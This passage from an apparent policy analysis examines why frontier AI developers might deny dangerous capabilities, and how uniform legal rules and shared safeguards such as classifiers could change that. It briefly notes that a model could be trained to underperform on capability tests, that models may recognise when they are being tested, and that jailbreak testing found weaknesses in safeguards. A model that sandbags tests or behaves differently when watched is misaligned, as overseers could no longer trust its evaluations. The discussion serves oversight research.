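In the worked example, if detachment cuts the cost of safeguards (S) and delay (D) to almost nothing, only the costs of legal exposure and reputation remain. Conceding then costs 30 + 10 = $40 million instead of $180 million, well below the $100 million average cost of denying, so the developer tells the truth. But because it has built no safeguards and delayed nothing, the public gets a warning but faces the same unprotected model as it would after a denial.

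This developer's warning is a pure gain, because under the old rules it would have denied the capability and protected nobody. Removing the consequences loses protection when a developer would have admitted the capability anyway and then met its obligations. Anthropic did both at the lower weapons threshold in 2025, so this loss is a real possibility.

The developer doesn't need to remove every consequence. Suppose it still has to build the $40 million of safeguards but no longer has to wait for them. Conceding then costs 40 + 30 + 10 = $80 million, which is still less than $100 million, so the developer would concede even with a delay, as long as the delay cost less than $20 million. It would be better still to apply the safeguards to every powerful model, whatever the finding. The developer would then spend the $40 million either way, conceding would add only $40 million in legal and reputational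 costs, and the safeguards would stay in place. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections comes close to this. The approach fails at the higher thresholds if Karnofsky is right that no company can build the safeguards there without a long delay.

A developer's legal exposure might also fall, because it can hardly violate a goal it never promised to meet. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its statutory duties. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the framework weaker than the main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models.

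Candour has not obviously hurt Anthropic's reputation with investors. The company had already published two Risk Reports when it went public. The offering, on 19 November 2026, raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

### The value of a report that nobody has to act on

An honest report protects people only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic hopes that describing the gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations will raise public awareness and lead to better policy. Williams and Freund expect that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends deployment would provoke much less reaction than a pause.

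Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unprotected model has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that costs the public $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. Safeguards that removed 90% of the danger would be worth $90 million to the public. A report with a one-in-five chance of prompting somebody to halve the danger would be worth $10 million (0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million), or several times as much if a regulator with the power to order safeguards read it.

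The developer can also act on its own report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even where it hasn't committed to one. Soon after the company went public, Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop".

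A company can evidently still slow down after removing the consequences it attached to a finding. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic made a long and costly pause, and a six-week delay is at least a step in that direction. But outsiders have no rule they could use to predict which finding would cause the next delay, or to object if no delay came.

### What the Risk Reports have conceded so far

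Before 2026, Anthropic's closest equivalent to a Risk Report was its safeguards report of May 2025, in which it tried to show that it had met the ASL-3 standard. In the first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic instead assessed how much catastrophic risk its systems posed in several categories. However, an outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

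The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was more forthcoming. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers that the company had previously missed, and rated that risk higher in retrospect. It listed as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The brokerage Webull reports that Anthropic still placed its models below the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

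In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose.

The reports so far show more candour about mistakes and uncertainty, but no clear increase in concessions. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low in all four categories it assessed, and it did not concede that the threshold for automated research had been reached. Its policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks, so it had nothing to concede about them. Removing the consequences may not explain the extra candour. Williams and Freund note that the contents of Risk Reports broadly match what California and the European Union now expect developers to report, so Anthropic might have disclosed much of this anyway.

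A concession at one of the higher thresholds, where the old policy might have required a pause, would be much stronger evidence, and there may already have been one. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* relayed a claim in the Financial Times that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before going public. Techkoll's article is an AI-written summary of the newspaper's headline and opening lines, so it is weak evidence about which part was activated. If Anthropic has conceded that its models can dramatically speed up AI research, it did so in the week when the admission could have hurt it most with investors, and the case for detaching consequences from findings is considerably stronger than it looks from the first two reports.

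## Imposing the same requirements on every developer

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause largely because its rivals had made no such commitment. An obvious remedy is to impose the same requirements on every developer, so that a developer loses less business to its rivals when it admits that a model has a dangerous capability.

A *symmetric requirement* is a duty that applies in the same form to every developer whose models are comparably capable. People use the idea for three different arrangements, and a law can contain one without the others:

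- **Common procedure.** Every developer must take the same steps, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. Each developer still decides what its framework promises.
- **Common safeguards.** Every developer whose model has a given ability must protect it equally well. For example, any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would have to resist jailbreaks to the same standard.
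- **Common trigger.** Every developer's duty begins at the same event, which outsiders can check. The event might be a training run above a certain size.

A duty that begins when a developer judges its own model to be dangerous can fall on one developer and not another, even if the law is worded the same for everyone. Two companies with equally capable models can reach different judgments, and only the one that admits its model is dangerous has to do anything.

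### The worked example with rivals included

In the worked example, D, the cost of delay and lost business, is $100 million for a developer that delays alone. Suppose D falls to $30 million if rivals also concede and delay. Conceding then costs 40 + 30 + 30 + 10 = $110 million, while a false denial still costs $100 million on average.

| | Rivals concede | Rivals deny |
|---|---|---|
| This developer concedes | $110 million | $180 million |
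| This developer denies | $100 million | $100 million |

This developer does better by denying that its model has dangerous capabilities, whatever its rivals do, so a law that only requires developers to act on their own findings would not change what it reports.

It comes close, though. If several companies concede that their models have a capability, a denial from another company with a similar model looks odd. That should raise *q*, the chance of exposure, which would only have to rise from 0.2 to just over 0.22 to close the gap.

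At a *q* of 0.25, a false denial costs $125 million on average, and a developer's best answer depends on what it expects from its rivals. If they concede with probability *p*, conceding costs 180 − 70*p* on average, in millions of dollars, which is less than the cost of denying only if *p* is above about 0.79. The industry could therefore settle into a stable pattern in which every developer concedes, or one in which every developer denies, because each expects the others to do the same. A common rule helps only if it makes developers confident that their rivals will concede.

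Imposing the same requirements on every developer might also make the safeguards cheaper. For its most dangerous thresholds, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable thieves outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats, since a rival that stole the model would have to guard it just as well. The more developers and countries the regime covered, the fewer thieves each company would have to defend against. This saving is speculative, because the most capable thieves work for states, which would be the hardest to bring into the regime.

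### Triggers that the developer doesn't control

An external trigger changes the developer's calculation far more. If the law requires safeguards and a delay for every model above a certain size, the developer pays S and D whatever it says about the model's abilities. Conceding then adds only $40 million, as it does when a developer chooses to protect every powerful model. The developer therefore concedes without having to guess what its rivals will do.

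The drawback is that the trigger only approximates danger. In the example, a developer with a large but harmless model would spend 40 + 30 = $70 million on unnecessary safeguards and delay, while a developer with a small but dangerous model would face no requirements.

Training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply because a company knows roughly how big a training run will be before it starts. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The department must aim for simple definitions that let a company know in advance whether the law covers it and that someone other than the developer can verify.

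Compute becomes a less accurate measure of danger over time. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of these will presumably be well behind the best models of their day. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a model below the threshold may eventually match one that is above it now.

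Revenue is also easy to check, but it tracks danger even less closely. It indicates which companies can afford to comply, yet a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would fall below any revenue threshold, however capable its models were.

Requirements based on a shared test score would match a model's danger most closely. For example, every developer could be required to run the three cyberattack tests that OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex, with passing scores set by an outside body. A model that passed all three would need the safeguards, whatever its developer thought of the result. But a developer could train its model to do badly or make little effort to bring out its abilities, and the tests would need constant replacement as models improved. A law could use compute to decide which models must be tested and the scores to decide which need the safeguards, which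 would exempt most harmless models from the safeguards. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, similarly proposes defining the models that need vetting by both training volume and capability.

### What the laws require

The four main laws on frontier AI all use an external trigger to decide which developers they cover, but none uses one to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

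| Law | Which developers it covers | Common procedure | Common safeguards | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Yes | No | The developer's own assessment |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | Yes | No | The developer's own assessment |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework duties from 2028) | The same | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | No | The developer's own assessment |
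| EU, AI Act with its Code of Practice | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add others | Yes, in more detail | Partly | The developer's own assessment, which the EU's AI Office can challenge |

The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten topics, including how the company defines "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards "based on the results" of its assessments against those thresholds. The company therefore sets the thresholds, judges whether its model has crossed them and chooses what to do next.

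The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model. The developer can't stay silent about a model, but it can still report that the risk is low.

New York came closest to imposing common safeguards. According to BillTrack50's summary (2025), the legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied whether or not the developer classed the model as dangerous under its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought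 the Act into line with California's law. The version published by the New York State Senate repeals the earlier text and lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

Illinois uses the same template. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer complies with the law. An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own framework, but a company that promised little in its framework could pass the audit without doing much.

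The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further by obliging developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Every signatory must assess certain risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. But signatories propose their own capability tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, so how uniform the safeguards become will depend on how often the AI Office rejects those proposals.

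### Whether enforcing a developer's promises rewards weak ones

In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab argues that if a law penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, the legally safest framework is one that is hard to break. She expects the law to reward frameworks that minimise findings of noncompliance rather than ones that minimise catastrophic risk.

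Her reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose one developer promises to pause at a threshold and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both developers' models cross the threshold and neither developer pauses, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The same incentive applied in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law only because OpenAI's framework named specific safeguards for a model at the High level.

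Existing frameworks are weak. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted every best practice already used by any of the twelve would score 51%.

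However, these scores don't show that enforcement weakens frameworks. The companies wrote their frameworks when hardly any law enforced them, so they had other reasons for being vague. A better test would be to score the same companies again after several years of enforcement and see whether promises that a court could apply had become rarer.

Anthropic's behaviour fits Schwab's prediction, though only loosely. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its separate compliance framework also lets it keep its ambitious goals in another document, which the law may not cover. But Anthropic gave reasons for the change that had nothing to do with fines, so the timing may be a coincidence.

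The state laws give some protection against weak frameworks. A company has to address all ten topics, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Critics can then object, and customers or staff may care, so deleting a strong promise is embarrassing. However, these rules give a new developer no reason to make a strong promise.

A similar problem affects risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a company has to report only what its risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it. SB 53 has a version of this gap. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Their frameworks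 must also describe how they assess that risk, so they can't ignore it altogether, but they can still do a shallow assessment and send a short, reassuring summary.

One remedy is a legal minimum for frameworks. New York's *Senate Bill S10456*, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require the state's new AI office to set standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" and to review them every year. This would stop companies from competing to promise less. But a company could still deny that its model had reached the point where the standards applied, unless the office also defined that point. The office would have until July 2028 to adopt the first standards, and developers will have released many more models by then.

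### Promises that depend on competitors

Without a binding rule, a developer can promise to be as careful as its rivals. Anthropic makes three such commitments in an appendix to its policy:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
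| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

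These promises don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know which situation it is in.

The two promises to delay have another weakness. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the company can avoid the duty to delay by finding that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic loses less by admitting that a model has crossed the threshold than it did under the old policy, because it no longer has to stop while careless rivals continue, but it still has an incentive to deny it.

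OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the level of danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

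That last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but the least careful company can still lead the others to weaken their protections. Suppose, on an invented scale of protection, that five developers are at 10 and a sixth releases a model at 4. If all five had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 5 without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. The main obstacle to this is the requirement to judge the overall risk, and each company makes that judgment itself.

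Promises to match careful rivals are safer, but if every developer promises to be strict once all the others are, they can all remain lax without breaking a promise. Either one developer has to become strict first, or an outsider has to impose requirements on all of them at once.

In September 2026, two leading companies asked for something closer to that. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Coordinating the pace needs wider agreement, but a few days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,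 implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

These calls are some evidence that the companies think only common rules can solve their problem. They are weaker evidence that the companies would accept a trigger they didn't control, because a company can support national rules in general and still oppose one that would stop its next model.

### Whether binding rules can pass, and whom they would reach

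Laws requiring common procedures have been fairly easy to pass. The software distributor Carahsoft reports in *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the Illinois House approved the bill by 110 votes to 0. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws have created a de facto national standard, because the major developers will operate in all three states.

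Requiring the same safeguards of every developer has met much more resistance. Andrews reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told New York's legislators the original RAISE bill would create "a reporting and compliance bureaucracy". The group also argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use of their products and would probably withhold advanced models from New York. After the governor signed a weaker law, Andrews attributed the changes, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The duty that New York dropped was the one that would have limited what developers could release, though one state's experience can't prove a general pattern.

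President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. The administration's policy framework also asks Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development. If Congress did so without adopting a comparable rule, developers would lose even the common procedure they have now.

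Support for federal rules grew during 2026. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which private bodies would check developers. But the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary, and Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A federal law that could hold back a model was unlikely to pass while he took that position.

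The federal government has also acted against a single company, issuing an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Sexton writes that the order followed another company's discovery of a jailbreak, not a systematic evaluation, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no such order despite similar capabilities. His evidence for the similarity is weak, since he cites only a comparison of how well the two models write code. Still, an order like this imposes the full cost of lost business on one developer while its rivals keep selling. If companies expect such an order when a weakness becomes known, they have another reason not to disclose weaknesses.

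On paper, the state laws also apply to foreign companies. Crowell & Moring note that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. A foreign company with American customers or assets has a reason to comply, but one that has neither and only posts its model's weights online for anyone to download has much less to fear from a state attorney general.

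Such open-weight models leave the hardest gap to close, because a user who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't add new ones to copies that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed models by months rather than years. If a closed model's release is delayed six months for safeguards, and an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability appears after four, the delay prevents misuse for only about four months. Those months may still be valuable, particularly if people use them to fix vulnerable software or prepare for attacks.

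D also stays high for developers bound by a rule if some of their competitors aren't. If rules bind only half of the competition in the worked example, D might be about $65 million, halfway between $30 million and $100 million. Conceding would then cost $145 million, more than the $100 million average cost of denying. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Without that, the law might have to rely more on an external trigger, which works even when rivals aren't bound. However, the developers bound by the law would then lose business to those rivals.

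### The case against uniform duties

Uniform duties are hardest on small companies because many safeguards cost about the same whatever the company's size. In the worked example, safeguards costing $40 million take 8% of yearly revenue from a developer that earns $500 million but 0.2% from one that earns $20 billion. A rule that large companies find annoying could drive a smaller rival out of the market, so there is reason to be a little suspicious when large companies ask for regulation.

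The state laws deal with this by exempting developers below the revenue line from most duties. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded in the same bill that their models may eventually pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Anthropic also wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. An exemption makes sense while only rich companies can build dangerous models. As the cost of reaching a given ability falls, the exemption excuses more of the companies the rule is meant to bind. Subsidised testing or shared safeguards would help small developers without leaving their models unprotected.

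A uniform rule can also require the wrong thing of every developer. When companies choose their own methods, they can copy the ones that work, and a bad method does limited damage. Anthropic came to regard fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid and now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low. That allows better safeguards but makes the requirements less uniform because, as the company acknowledges, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It therefore thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

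## Sharing safeguards among developers

Even if the law required the same protection from every developer, each would still have to build it, and they would duplicate much of the work. A company that could use a safeguard another had already built would spend less when it admitted that its own model was dangerous.

A *shared safeguard* is a protection that one organisation builds and other developers use on their own models. It could be a finished classifier, the data for training one, or a service that checks requests for several companies. Test results show what a model can do, and incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. Neither is a safeguard, because neither blocks anything, but a developer can learn from either that it needs one.

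The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reports, which a company usually has to send to an authority after a defined event, from voluntary information sharing. It warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a duty to report. Voluntary sharing is closer to sharing a safeguard than incident reporting is. For instance, a developer can use a collection of known jailbreaks to improve a classifier, though the collection doesn't block anything by itself.

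### Which costs developers can share

| Part of the work | Can another organisation supply it? |
|---|---|
| Research on how to build a good classifier | Yes |
| Rules on what to block, and training examples | Yes, though companies may draw the line in different places |
| The classifier itself | Partly, because some designs work with only one model |
| Intelligence about attackers and known jailbreaks | Yes |
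| Screening of DNA orders | Yes, since the companies that make DNA can do it |
| Building the classifier into products | No |
| False alarms, complaints and exemptions | No |
| Security around the model's weights | Methods only |

DNA screening is the easiest safeguard to share. A company that makes custom DNA can check whether a customer has ordered a dangerous sequence, and the check works whichever AI model the customer used.

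If Anthropic had borrowed a classifier, it would still have had to do all the internal work that Karnofsky describes, such as dealing with complaints and exemptions, although an efficient classifier would have been cheaper to run. The company would also have had to adjust its production systems every time the classifier changed.

### What the classifiers cost to run

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* how the company built them. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model generated examples of both kinds,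 and the researchers used these to train one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the safeguarded model's answers as it wrote them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced these with a classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together. That improved protection but took 50% more compute. They then added a first stage that uses little compute, checks every conversation, and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity while it writes.

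| System | Computing cost | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, 2025 paper | 23.7% on top of running the model | 0.38 percentage points more than without it |
| First generation, 2026 tests | 100 (baseline) | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last four rows show compute relative to the first-generation system and count all refusals on live traffic, which is nearly all harmless. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

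Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That probably overstates the improvement, because the original increase of 0.38 points was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic said at the time that it wasn't statistically significant. The drop is about a third if measured from the 0.073% in the 2026 tests.

The reduction in computation is much larger and doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. They would have found about four at the first generation's rate, so the improvement could be partly luck.

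The probe is the part that saves the most money, but it is also the hardest to share. It needs almost no extra computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But a probe trained on one model's internal activity won't work unchanged on another's, so each developer would have to train its own. Anthropic could share its method and data instead. Its researchers needed only about a quarter of their dataset to train the probe, and using more didn't help.

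Anthropic built the second-stage classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, so giving it to a rival would mean giving away much of a product. Anthropic could run the classifier for other companies as a service, but those companies would have to send Anthropic their customers' conversations.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download and use to judge whether content breaks a written policy. A company can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI hasn't published the models' computing overhead or rate of wrongful refusals, but it reports that safety reasoning with its similar internal tool took up to 16% of total computing in some launches.

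OpenAI released two safeguard models but kept a better tool for internal use. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the internal tool scored 52.2% on a test that required the right answer under several policies at once, compared with 46.3% for the larger public model and 43.6% for the smaller. The gap nearly vanished on two easier tests. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than either public model.

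An independent comparison, *Paved with True Intents* (2026), timed several open safeguards on the same hardware. The larger OpenAI model took 24.66 milliseconds per prompt and scored 0.807 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or raises false alarms. WildGuard, a much smaller model, scored 0.804 in about a quarter of the time. A developer looking for a free classifier therefore has options that are cheaper to run than OpenAI's, at least for the general kinds of harm in these tests.

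An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. If scientists' requests about advanced chemistry and biology made up 1% of traffic and drew every refusal, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those requests were refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Some of those refusals may come from the models' own training rather than from a classifier. A company that sells mainly to laboratories might find another developer's classifier unusable, even though it works well for that developer.

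### What developers have shared so far

The clearest attempt at a shared safeguard is a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude and then gave Anthropic an unclassified list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, so it did not have to show the agency any users' conversations. A private company would have struggled to compile that list alone, so sharing provided knowledge as well as saving money.

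The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios noted in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) that it missed the other 5.2%. Anthropic also gives an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In live use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic cleared them with a second tool that reviewed flagged conversations together.

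Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Each company would still have to build its own. The Forum's February 2026 progress report doesn't mention the classifier.

The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025. The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities, and may use it only for safety and security. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for handling requests that could serve either research or an attack. The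 Forum, which is the companies' own organisation, says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements but gives no figures.

ROOST, a non-profit with $27 million, builds open-source safety tools for platforms that lack their own, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community where users compare results. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). These tools should help a small company moderate ordinary content, but stopping a determined group that wants a biological weapon is much harder.

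No leading developer in these cases publicly gave a rival a finished safeguard for a capability at one of its thresholds. The companies have shared information, methods and general-purpose tools, which lower S by less than a finished safeguard would.

### The worked example with a borrowed safeguard

If the developer in the worked example can borrow $25 million worth of the safeguard work, S falls from $40 million to $15 million, and conceding costs 15 + 100 + 30 + 10 = $155 million. A false denial still costs $100 million on average, so the developer would still deny the capability. It would do so even if the safeguard were free, since conceding would then cost $140 million.

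A ready-made safeguard could help more by shortening the delay. With S at $15 million, the developer would concede if the cost of delay, D, fell below $45 million, so borrowing the safeguard would have to cut D by more than half. That is plausible if the developer is waiting only for a classifier, but much less so if it also has to strengthen its security or spend months adapting the classifier to the new model.

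The safeguard also has to be ready in time. The first developer to reach a threshold is the most tempted to deny it and usually has nobody to borrow a safeguard from. Sharing therefore mainly helps the companies that follow, unless somebody builds the safeguard in advance. The nuclear classifier shows that this is possible, because Anthropic and the NNSA built it without announcing that any model had crossed a nuclear threshold. A government or an industry body could pay for similar work on the next cyber or biological threshold before any company has a finding it might want to deny.

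### Why companies keep safety work to themselves

A leading developer that shares a safeguard has paid for the research and helps its rivals reach the market sooner. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* calls the withholding of safety work for commercial gain "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It may also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

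The evidence that companies hoard safety research for these reasons is mostly anecdotal, and the essay calls parts of it speculative. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company does not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it publishes most of its work on extinction-level risks, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly free policy in which staff weigh the value of publishing against the effort.

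There are also innocent explanations. Writing a good paper takes time, and some findings would help attackers or speed up rivals' work on more capable models. The self-driving car industry offers firmer evidence that commercial motives matter. The essay describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people in the industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

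Companies also have selfish reasons to share safeguards. A disaster involving one developer's model could bring lawsuits, regulation and public anger for all of them. Anthropic published its classifier research in enough detail for rivals to copy the main ideas, though it withheld some specifics for security. Publishing can also put pressure on competitors. If a competitor has promised, as Anthropic has, to match better safeguards that are available at similar cost, it has less excuse for not adopting the published ones. A regulator could strengthen the incentive to share by paying developers for safeguards they make available to others.

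### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Competitors that work together risk breaking US antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some legislators, regulators and smaller companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

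Sharing a classifier probably wouldn't raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise such concerns. The statement covered technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, rather than prices, output or business plans. A classifier or a list of jailbreaks resembles that technical material.

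Current and former officials mostly agree. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, has offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration.

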